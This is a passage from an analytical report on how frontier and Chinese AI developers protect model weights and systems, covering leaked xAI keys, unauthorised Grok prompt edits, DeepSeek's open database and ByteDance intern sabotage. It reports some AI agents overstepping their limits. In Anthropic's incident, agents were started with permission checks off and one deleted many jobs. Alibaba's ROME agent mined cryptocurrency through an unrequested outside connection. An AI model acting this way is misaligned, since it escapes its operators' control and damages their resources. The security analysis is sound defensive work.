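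The known victims lost emails, and there is no public evidence that the group went after an AI developer. But the method is a risk for any lab that relies on a provider's login service. Hardware security keys stop phishing but don't help against a forged token, because the attacker skips the login. Using several clouds limits some of the damage, since a forged Microsoft token doesn't work at Amazon. This helps more against sabotage or outages than against theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

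### What Anthropic has built itself

Anthropic introduced two-person approval and limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 standard. ASL-3 is the company's label for the protections around its more dangerous models and is different from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls against the theft of model weights. It includes a break-in at a cloud provider among the routes it plans for.

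Anthropic's controls are best understood as a series of obstacles. If an attacker tricks an employee into opening a malicious program, the employee's laptop should block it, because it runs only approved software. An attacker who steals a login still needs the employee's hardware key and a laptop that Anthropic manages. A stolen token for a privileged cloud account expires within an hour. It should also be useless from the attacker's own computer, because Anthropic blocks sensitive operations from outside approved networks. This network restriction might have stopped someone with a forged Microsoft token, provided that the cloud provider's software applied it correctly.

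An attacker who gets past all this still needs a second employee to approve access to the weights, and then has to move several terabytes out unnoticed. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes over an uncapped link of 10 gigabits per second. A cap of 100 megabits per second would increase that to about 44 hours, or 11 if the attacker first compressed the model to a quarter of its size. Anthropic doesn't publish its actual limit, but any such cap gives the security team more time to respond.

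Some of these controls rely on the cloud providers' software to enforce rules that the lab sets. Anthropic uses the providers' policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its control, and the hourly login applies to accounts on the providers' systems.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay critical of frontier developers' security, credits Anthropic with one measure that RAND requires only at SL4, the list of approved software. It counts the bandwidth limit as partial progress because Anthropic enforces it in the network and not yet in hardware.

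Anthropic says its controls are meant to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. State attackers with new zero-days and "sophisticated insiders" are "out of scope". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition requires no special skill, so it includes an ordinary engineer who works on those systems every day. RAND's SL3, by contrast, requires a developer to be able to stop insiders.

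By August 2026 the scope was unchanged. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop the excluded attackers. It also removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of its August report, without saying which six. Removing them is sensible if they would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't tell how well most of the controls work.

In the August report, Anthropic also describes a failure of internal monitoring. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't be sure because its monitoring recorded neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' actions. Google, by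 contrast, had logs that let it reconstruct what Linwei Ding had taken. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably block such agents, but its automatic monitoring still doesn't cover some employees and some work on sensitive machines.

Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal that addresses this gap: by January 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 2027, it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of smaller security improvements. It has already built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This might be especially useful on rented machines, where someone outside the company could have tampered with the model.

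The company has also tried to reduce the risk from its own staff. Constantin reports that it has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for insider threats. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. The company says in its prospectus that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

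### What OpenAI has built itself

OpenAI has published less about its controls than Anthropic has, and its most detailed account is from June 2024. It said then that more than one person had to approve access to the storage that holds sensitive weights, and that its research systems could connect only to a fixed list of internet addresses. Those measures resemble Anthropic's two-person rule and outbound limits. OpenAI may have improved them since, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds some evidence that it is taking steps towards SL4.

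The essay quotes a promise from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If a model reaches the highest risk category, "Critical", OpenAI will apply extra security during development, even if it never releases the model. This is useful because a lab's unreleased models may be its most dangerous, and some have no safeguards against misuse. But OpenAI gives few details of the extra security, and a model below the Critical threshold might still be more dangerous than anything the company has released.

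More is known about OpenAI's offices. According to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises, the company has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" around some areas and separated visitors' meeting rooms from those for staff. It has hired from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. These measures are meant to stop spies who eavesdrop, recruit staff or walk in. They make sense because OpenAI's research ideas could leak in conversation, and the report mentions a bug in one of the company's meeting rooms.

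Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services recruit people, which few software engineers do. But a senior hire is weak evidence of a strong defence, because OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its security chief has a large team or the authority to delay a launch. Anthropic has disclosed more controls and more weaknesses, which makes it easier to assess than OpenAI but doesn't make it more secure.

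### Whether the independent labs lack resources

A few years ago, OpenAI and Anthropic probably had fewer resources for security than Google DeepMind because they lacked a parent like Alphabet. That disadvantage now seems smaller, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by June.

Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the share sale brought in another $81.3 billion. A team of 1,000 security engineers costing $1 million each per year would take $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the cash it had before the sale. Anthropic could also cover the team's quarterly cost of $250 million from current earnings. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent,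 or about $1.8 billion of profit.

Renting narrows the gap with Google further. In the invented example used for Google DeepMind, the parent's hardware and data-centre team supplied 270 of the AI division's 396, while the independent developer had only its own 250. If the developer rented all its machines from the parent, it would benefit from the hardware team almost as much as the division does, which would bring its total to about 520. The team is worth less to a tenant than to the division because a tenant can't order changes to the hardware. A lab with five providers also can't add up all their teams, since each team protects only the copy in its own data centres. But on these assumptions, a large independent lab could match a division of Google.

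Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says the labs' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match the risks they describe, and that they could do much more and should be required to. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports her remarks alongside reviews that place both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic replies that it is investing heavily to improve.

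Without published security budgets, outsiders can't check her comparison directly, but planned spending on computing shows that money is available. Forlini reports plans to spend up to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz counts commitments of roughly $800 billion. Spending 1 percent of the lower figure on security would give Anthropic a security budget of about $5.7 billion. Its executives also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the company says it can't stop a capable state from stealing its models. Her criticism seems fair to that extent.

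It is less clear how much the money could speed up security improvements. The roadmap suggests that skilled people and management attention are scarcer than money. One of Anthropic's two moonshot projects was a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the project's first deadline from May to September so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built the prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not put much work into the physical security for them, "in favor of other work".

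Anthropic spent most of its effort on that project finding out how much the extra security would reduce productivity. Researchers work more slowly when they can't freely move code and data in and out of their systems, and a lab under competitive pressure may mind that more than the expense of guards and engineers. A larger security budget wouldn't remove this slowdown, which probably explains more of the labs' caution about adding security than any shortage of funds.

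## What do xAI's leaked keys and unauthorised system-prompt changes show?

xAI's best-known security failures involved controls that cost little. In 2025, two people accidentally published secret keys to its models, and twice someone changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without proper approval. Free software, ordinary settings and a person to answer email would have prevented these incidents or cut them short. That makes a lack of money an unlikely explanation, and poor priorities and very fast growth more likely ones. As far as anyone has reported, none of the incidents exposed model weights.

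### The first leaked key

An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service, and anyone who finds it can use the service too. Programmers sometimes save a key in a settings file next to their code, then accidentally publish the whole folder on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

A member of xAI's technical staff leaked a key on GitHub in early 2025. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets and continuously scans GitHub, spotted the key on 2 March and sent a free automatic warning to the employee's xAI address. The key stayed online for almost two more months, until Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found it independently and wrote about it on LinkedIn. It still worked when GitGuardian checked on 30 April.

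The key gave access to at least 60 models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site. Some were public versions of Grok, and others were unreleased, experimental or private. One was called "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought xAI had fine-tuned some of the models, meaning trained them further, on data from Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla.

Anyone with the key could query these models with the employee's access. They might have extracted confidential facts about rockets or cars that a model had learned in training, and they could have previewed xAI's next products or collected answers for distillation. They could not have copied the weights through the key, because an API returns only a model's answers. Caturegli saw no sign that the key gave access to user or government data. A GitGuardian executive warned that an attacker might alter a model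 or plant code in xAI's software, but nobody has shown that this key allowed either. GitGuardian stopped investigating once it had seen which models the key could access.

Reporting the leak was harder than it should have been. According to GitGuardian, xAI's website had no security.txt, a standard file with contact details for security researchers. Musk's social network X had one, but it had expired in January 2024. GitGuardian spent a few hours finding an email address. xAI replied 12 hours after GitGuardian emailed, asking it to resubmit the report through xAI's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. A few hours later, xAI revoked the key without telling GitGuardian.

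xAI fixed the problem within about a day of a warning reaching the company. Most of the delay came earlier, because the first warning went only to the employee who had made the mistake. He may have missed it or not understood how much access the key gave. If xAI had scanned GitHub for its own keys, it would not have had to rely on him.

### The second leaked key

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez published a script on GitHub that contained another xAI key. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies but was by then a government employee in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team. The key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest of which was four days old.

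Caturegli emailed Elez, and the script soon disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key still worked the next day. Anyone who had copied it could keep using it until xAI revoked it. On the same day, xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million.

Elez also had access to sensitive databases at several government departments, but there is no evidence that the key gave access to any of them. Like the first key, this one let people query models but not copy their weights.

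KrebsOnSecurity's July article says the first leaker also worked for DOGE, whereas its May article calls him an xAI employee. The May version is probably right, since GitGuardian saw an xAI email address on the published code, though he may have done both jobs. In the second leak, xAI had less control over the person because it could hardly supervise a government employee's GitHub account. It could still decide how many models his key gave access to and when the key stopped working.

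CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* quotes Randolph Barr, security chief at the software company Cequence, who calls this kind of leak "completely detectable". Programs such as TruffleHog and Gitleaks search code for keys automatically, and a secrets manager stores keys outside the code. Barr adds that the tools only work if someone acts on their alerts.

Setting xAI's keys to expire after a week would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed the leak. The first key worked for at least 59 days after GitGuardian found it. Anthropic's logins for privileged cloud accounts expire after an hour. The main drawback of expiry dates is the engineering time they require, since programs stop working when their keys expire unless the company automates the replacement.

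### The unauthorised prompt changes

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a deployed model before the user's text. Adding one sentence to it can change the answers every user gets. Someone who can edit the prompt without approval can therefore damage the model's integrity without changing its weights.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added this without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee used to work at OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change. xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

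Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He had a point, because xAI let users read the prompt and they caught the problem quickly. A rival with a secret prompt might have left a similar instruction in place for months. But xAI's own review should have caught the change before it went live.

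Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to a picture of a dog or a question about a baseball player. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke company policy by directing Grok to give a "specific response" on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible, whom xAI didn't name, had got around the review process.

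xAI then made several promises, which Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub with a record of changes, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI was still sharing prompt changes on GitHub in July, but this gives outsiders only a limited view of what shapes Grok's behaviour. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may also steer Grok by other means, such as further training. Someone tampering with Grok could use those means too, and the changes would not appear in a published prompt.

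The prompt changes are more worrying than the keys as a sign of how xAI handles insiders. The keys leaked by accident, whereas in May someone with access deliberately bypassed a check that was supposed to involve a second person in order to change the prompt. RAND's SL3 relies on the same kind of check to stop one employee from copying the weights, though xAI may well enforce it more strictly for weights than for a chatbot's instructions.

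### The July 2025 incident had another cause

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions. Unlike with the earlier prompt changes, xAI didn't blame an unauthorised edit, though people often group the incidents together.

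xAI tested the instructions to find out which ones had caused the trouble. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025) reproduces the company's explanation, which is unusually specific for a public account of a failure. xAI also removed the old code and published the new prompt.

Testing before release was the control that failed here, and monitoring was also slow. The update was live for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the bad answers that morning, which means it took at least three hours to switch the chatbot off. It had promised round-the-clock monitoring less than two months earlier.

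### From xAI to SpaceXSI

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The AI unit, which also owns X, renamed itself SpaceXAI in July (Gizmodo, 2026). In October, Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

Like Google DeepMind, xAI now has a parent company, and it could benefit from that company's security staff. SpaceX builds rockets and works for the government, so it presumably has experience in guarding technical secrets. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this helps xAI, and the same is true at Google. Closer ties also bring risks. The first leaked key belonged to xAI but may have exposed SpaceX's and Tesla's data, because Musk's companies were already sharing data.

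In mid-2026, SpaceX was buying Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools. Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem with data flows in the weeks before the August launch of a new agent, Grok Bot. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes their inquiry. The inquiry doesn't prove that any data went where it shouldn't have, and Cursor's staff deserve credit for investigating.

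SpaceX's security now also matters to at least one rival. Anthropic uses its rented capacity at Colossus 1 to serve Claude's subscribers, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). A model can't run without its weights, so copies of Claude's weights are almost certainly on machines in a SpaceX building.

The unit has also lost many of the people who built its systems. An investment adviser critical of SpaceX wrote in a letter that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Departures on this scale can leave a company with nobody who remembers which old keys and accounts still work.

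### The open Grok Build apps

In November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported on Grok Build, a tool that makes web apps from a user's description. It checked 37,571 live apps and could open 35,578 (94.7 percent) without logging in. Most were harmless games, calculators and landing pages. About 2 percent of the open apps, or roughly 700, held data that Claroc rated severe or critical. In *Grok Build*, Cornelißen (2026) mentions a patient's laboratory results from an intensive care unit and a time-tracking app with 18 accounts and their unencrypted passwords.

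Employees of SpaceXSI and X had made 24 of the open apps. These included a sales map with 594 customer accounts, a training plan that listed internal system addresses, and a confidential advertising proposal to a US federal agency.

When Claroc published an app from its own paid account, the tool had already selected "Anyone with the link". People could find these links without guessing the random characters in them, because some internet services record the site addresses that computers look up and let people search the records.

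SpaceXSI disputes this account. According to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), the company says that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". If so, employees must have chosen to open the 24 staff apps rather than exposing them through a careless default, and the company apparently didn't check what its staff were publishing. It took those apps down within days of Claroc's report.

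### Few resources, poor priorities or fast growth?

Most of the controls that failed were cheap:

| Incident | What failed | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| First key, March to May 2025 | Scanning for secrets, expiry of keys, response to outside reports | Free or cheap software, some engineering, someone to read the reports |
| Second key, July 2025 | Scanning for secrets, quick revocation | Minutes of work, if someone is on duty |
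| Prompt changes, February and May 2025 | Compulsory review | A software setting and a colleague's time |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Testing before release, fast monitoring | A delay to each update, plus staff on every shift |
| Open apps, November 2026 | Cautious default settings, checks on what staff publish | A changed setting and fewer shared apps |

Round-the-clock monitoring is the most expensive item. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes about five employees, or $5 million a year at the $1 million per engineer assumed earlier for Anthropic. The AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). Not all of that revenue was available for security, particularly at a company buying so many chips, but a team of 100 security engineers would have cost about 3 percent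 of it.

xAI failed to use some security controls that are free, whereas a company short of money would probably have skipped only the expensive ones. It may still have lacked the security staff to find every key, replace it and persuade researchers to accept the interruption. But a company that can afford a giant data centre can afford those staff, so a shortage of them would reflect its priorities.

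Fast growth explains a good deal of what happened in early 2025. Nolan quotes the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who judged that xAI had gone from nothing to a model close to the best in the world in about a year. Babuschkin in effect attributed the February change to a new employee who didn't yet know the rules. Young companies also tend to give staff broad access because restricting it takes time.

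Growth is a weaker excuse for the repeated failures. The February change showed that xAI's review of prompts was unreliable, and someone bypassed it again in May. The first leaked key showed that xAI's keys lasted too long and gave too much access, and ten weeks after xAI revoked it, Elez published another key with similar access. Growth doesn't explain X's expired contact file either, because X was a much older company.

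Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that the company didn't prioritise safety while developing Grok and fired him for raising concerns. Сизов (2026) summarises the complaint in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*. The complaint is only one side's account, and the concerns it describes are about what Grok might say, such as discriminatory content or information about weapons of mass destruction. A company could neglect those problems and still protect its servers well.

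GitGuardian says every company leaks secrets and that it can't blame xAI for doing so. Anthropic accidentally published its own source code in 2026. xAI also let people read Grok's prompt, which made some of its mistakes easier to see, so its record may look worse than that of a more secretive developer. Its slowness to revoke leaked keys and its repeated review failures are harder to excuse, because xAI had been warned and could have fixed both.

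## How do Chinese startups compare with China's large technology companies?

China's large technology groups had security departments long before they trained AI models, while its AI startups have had to build theirs as they grew. The large groups have far more resources, but the public record doesn't show that they are proportionately better protected. In January 2025, the startup DeepSeek left a database open to anyone on the internet. Six months earlier, ByteDance, which has more than 100,000 employees, had discovered by chance that an intern was sabotaging its training runs. Cheap controls could have prevented or shortened both incidents, as at xAI.

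### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its app soon topped the download charts. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked how exposed DeepSeek was to outside attackers.

Wiz began by mapping DeepSeek's subdomains, which are addresses under the company's main domain, such as dev.deepseek.com. It found about 30 that anyone could reach from the internet. Most looked harmless and led to things like the chatbot, a status page or instructions for programmers.

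The researchers then looked for open ports. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections, and ordinary websites use ports 80 and 443. They found ports 8123 and 9000 also open at two of DeepSeek's addresses. These ports led to a database running on ClickHouse, free software that companies often use to store logs.

Wiz found the database within minutes of starting. It had no password, and ClickHouse's built-in web page for running commands on it was also open. Wiz used that page to list the tables and noticed one called log_stream, which held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, API keys, folder names and details of DeepSeek's internal services.

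Anyone who connected had full control of the database, so an intruder could presumably have changed or deleted the logs as well as read them. Depending on the settings, the intruder might also have used ClickHouse to copy other files from the server, including passwords, and then moved to other DeepSeek systems. Wiz says it didn't try any of this, but it did see some of the chats. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* mentions that the prompts Wiz viewed were in Chinese.

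When Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database, its researchers didn't know whom to tell. DeepSeek was young and reportedly had no press staff, so they wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*. Other accounts are vaguer, with CTech quoting "less than an hour" and CyberScoop reporting "within hours". Even the slowest of these is much faster than xAI's response to its first leaked key, which still worked almost two months after GitGuardian emailed the employee who had leaked it.

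It isn't clear how long the database was open. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, about three weeks after the oldest log entry. The exposure could have been shorter if DeepSeek started logging before it connected the database to the internet, or longer if it regularly deleted old logs. Engadget reports no evidence that anyone else found the database, while Silicon UK reports that Wiz thought others probably had. Both could be right, since someone who only read the logs would have had no reason to announce it.

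Nobody has reported that the database gave access to model weights. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so an attacker would have gained nothing by stealing them, but might have wanted an unreleased model. The leaked keys might have helped an attacker reach one, but Wiz stopped before testing that.

Wiz's account is credible, although Wiz benefits from publicity about the kind of mistake its products detect and now belongs to Google, which competes with DeepSeek. Wiz published the addresses, ports and command it used, and DeepSeek closed the database soon after the warning.

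A password or a firewall rule would have kept strangers out. DeepSeek could also have scanned for open ports itself. Each address has 65,535 possible ports, so 30 addresses have just under 2 million. A free program that scans 10,000 ports a second would check them all in less than four minutes. A company could run this scan every night, but someone would need to read the results.

*Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) reports that DeepSeek had to pause new sign-ups that week because of what it called a "large-scale malicious attack". There is no evidence linking the attack to the database. But DeepSeek was a small company that had suddenly attracted millions of users and many attackers, and it may have had nobody assigned to check for forgotten servers.

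Large companies make similar mistakes. In 2023, Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through a badly configured link. An open database is therefore weak evidence that startups are more careless than large companies.

### What the large groups have

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei all have large security departments and run response centres that take reports of flaws from outsiders, so a researcher who found an open database at one of them would know where to report it.

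Some researchers at China's large technology companies are among the best in the world at finding security flaws. In 2016, Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely took control of a Tesla's brakes. In 2021, a member of Alibaba Cloud's security team discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging program. But most of this work, like that of Google's Project Zero, protects things other than AI models, and a team with these skills may never have examined the servers where its own company trains its models.

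The four groups also have their own clouds, so their AI teams can train models on machines that the company itself guards. Huawei also designs AI chips and servers, so, like Google, it could build SL4's limits on outgoing data into its hardware. There is no public information on whether it has done so.

The Future of Life Institute describes two layers in Alibaba's approach: the team that develops its Qwen models and Alibaba's own security team. It's hard to tell how much the security team does to prevent theft, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An *anquan* team might work on stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers, keeping hackers out, or both.

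One incident shows how a second layer can help. Researchers at Alibaba were training an AI agent called ROME when, without being asked, it opened a connection to an outside computer and began using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers started to investigate only after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the suspicious traffic. The institute's reviewers credit Alibaba with having "properly addressed" an agent's unauthorised behaviour, probably in reference to this incident. A startup can rent a managed firewall too, but it also needs someone to respond to the alerts.

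China's large technology companies have more experience of being attacked. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters and copied emails and source code. Huawei has known for more than a decade that one of the world's most capable attackers is interested in it, which has given it a strong reason to improve its defences. Outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the agency out since then.

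Experience and size haven't always given the large companies good security. In 2019, the oversight board of a British centre that examined Huawei's telecoms equipment reported serious and systematic defects in the company's software engineering. The board was assessing Huawei's products rather than how well it protects its own network, but its report is one of the few independent assessments of security work at any of these companies. At Alibaba, a marketing consultant's software collected more than a billion pieces of user data from the shopping site Taobao over about eight months before the company noticed.

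ByteDance employees have misused their access to data before. In December 2022, the company admitted that employees trying to trace leaks to the press had improperly looked up journalists' TikTok data. Some of these employees worked in internal audit, which is responsible for detecting misconduct by other staff.

### What the startups have

The four startups are much smaller. Z.ai and MiniMax gave their staff numbers in the prospectuses for their stock-market listings, and the figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot are press estimates. All four have probably grown since. The last column applies RAND's SL3 minimum of 24 security staff or 5 percent of headcount:

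| Developer | Staff in 2025 | Main sources of money | Computing | Security team needed for SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Under 200 | The hedge fund High-Flyer, more recently outside investors | Largely its own machines | 24, or at least 12% of staff |
| Moonshot AI | About 300 | Venture investors and Alibaba | Mostly rented | 24, or about 8% |
| MiniMax | Just under 400 | Stock-market listing | Mostly rented | 24, or just over 6% |
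| Z.ai | Just under 900 | Stock-market listing | Mostly rented | About 45, or 5% |

The startups could afford teams of this size. If a security engineer costs 1 million yuan a year, a team of 24 costs 24 million yuan, or about $3.4 million. Z.ai and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million when they listed. DeepSeek was trying to raise 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in August 2026, according to a news summary published alongside DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*. A company of 200 would find it harder to give one job in eight to security staff, who don't build models and whose rules slow down model development.

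The prospectuses of Z.ai and MiniMax don't show whether the companies have made that decision, because they break down spending into categories such as research and marketing, and security isn't one of them. The best staffing figure for any of the four comes from Z.ai, which told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff. But the centre works on "immediate product safety", such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. Z.ai presumably has other people who protect its servers, but it hasn't said how many.

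Because Moonshot rents computing power, it can leave guards, locked cages and the handling of broken drives to Alibaba and its other providers, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. DeepSeek runs a large cluster of its own, which originally had about 10,000 Nvidia chips, so it has to protect the buildings and hardware as well as the software, with fewer people than the others. But it doesn't have to trust a cloud provider that also develops competing models, as Moonshot does with Alibaba.

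Renting cloud servers wouldn't necessarily have prevented DeepSeek's mistake, because the customer decides which databases to open to the internet. In 2022, someone offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. The police had stored the data on Alibaba Cloud, and security researchers found that a page for managing the database had been open without a password for more than a year. Alibaba's security department was far larger than DeepSeek's, but its customer still made much the same mistake.

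Small companies have some security advantages, including fewer old systems, fewer products through which an attacker could get in, and fewer people with access. A founder who knows all 200 employees may also notice if one of them behaves oddly. These advantages don't stop every leak. According to the same DoNews summary, DeepSeek had earlier paused its fundraising because its founder was unhappy that the record of a meeting had leaked. A conversation about how to train a model could leak in the same way, and a firewall wouldn't prevent either kind of leak.

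China's large technology companies publish little more than the startups do about how they protect their models. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. All three have signed a Chinese industry commitment that asks companies to prepare for security incidents in their infrastructure, assign clear responsibilities and make improvements afterwards. Signing doesn't show that a company has done these things. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute doesn't grade the other five Chinese developers, and it says it can't assess what any company spends on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

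There is the least evidence about Moonshot and MiniMax. Neither has had a publicly documented failure like DeepSeek's, but this doesn't mean that their security is better. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it had suddenly become famous, and researchers may not have looked as hard at the other two. The lack of published detail about their controls also doesn't prove that their security is weak. A startup could have excellent controls and see no benefit in describing them to attackers, or to a government that might make demands.

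### The sabotage at ByteDance

Being large does not necessarily protect a company against its own staff. In 2024 ByteDance had money, specialists and its own cloud, but one intern was able to disrupt colleagues' training runs.

Tian Keyu, a postgraduate at Peking University, was an intern in ByteDance's commercial products and technology department from 2021 until August 2024. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes the notice ByteDance sent to all staff in November 2024. In it, the company accused him of writing and altering code in June and July that year to attack a research project's training runs because he was unhappy about how the team shared its resources.

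Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise. A training run repeatedly feeds a model batches of data, measures its errors and adjusts its weights. The work is spread across many machines that have to wait for one another, so tampering with one can stall or spoil the whole run. Ordinary failures are also common. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and a few more caused by sabotage would have been easy to miss.

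The people involved disagree about how much damage Tian did. He told his side on a podcast in October 2026, and a group of colleagues then circulated a long reply, which three of them signed by name. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two versions, and 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, gives more of Tian's own words and ByteDance's position:

| Whose account | How long it lasted | What it affected |
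|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | Research tasks in one department, but not its main models or online services |
| Tian | About five times in roughly ten days | The programs of one other intern |
| The colleagues | Four months | LlamaGen, a research project on fewer than 100 chips, then Goku, a larger video project |

Tian says the other intern had been taking up shared resources and stopping people's programs, and that the team's manager did nothing. Tian used ChatGPT-style software to write a program that made the intern's jobs stop or hang. He denies that he wanted more computing power for himself, but accepts that he was wrong.

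According to the colleagues, the Goku team spent May to July rerunning jobs, reading logs and moving work between machines to find out why training kept failing. Infrastructure specialists from another part of ByteDance also lost time on it. The colleagues say that Tian took part in the meetings about the cause of the failures, which would mean the team discussed its suspicions in front of the person responsible.

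The team found the cause by luck. On 30 July, someone investigating yet another failure noticed strange changes to the data-loading code in PyTorch, the free software the team used for training. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to the machine. The next day, the team found many files in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training, including code that interfered with how a model learns from its errors. Tian said ByteDance then quickly cut off his access.

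The colleagues' version is the most detailed, and 凤凰网 found that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors on the Goku paper. But the colleagues are also the people Tian harmed, and they wrote partly to warn investors about him. Tian had just raised nearly $30 million for a startup and had an obvious reason to play the matter down. ByteDance also had reasons to play it down, at least in public. In October 2024 it said that rumours of damage to more than 8,000 chips and losses in the millions of dollars were exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

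The colleagues also make a more serious allegation about another project, which Tian led and which used more than a thousand chips. They say he gave the team a model to test that was supposedly the result of this training but was really PixArt, which anyone could download. He allegedly set it to add the word "City" to every request, so that colleagues who typed the same request into PixArt would get a different picture. Tian had not responded to the allegation by mid-October 2026, and no court is known to have ruled on it. If the allegation is true, ByteDance couldn't tell for some time whether a model on its own systems was the one it had paid to train. A developer with that problem would also struggle to notice if a spy had replaced or altered a model.

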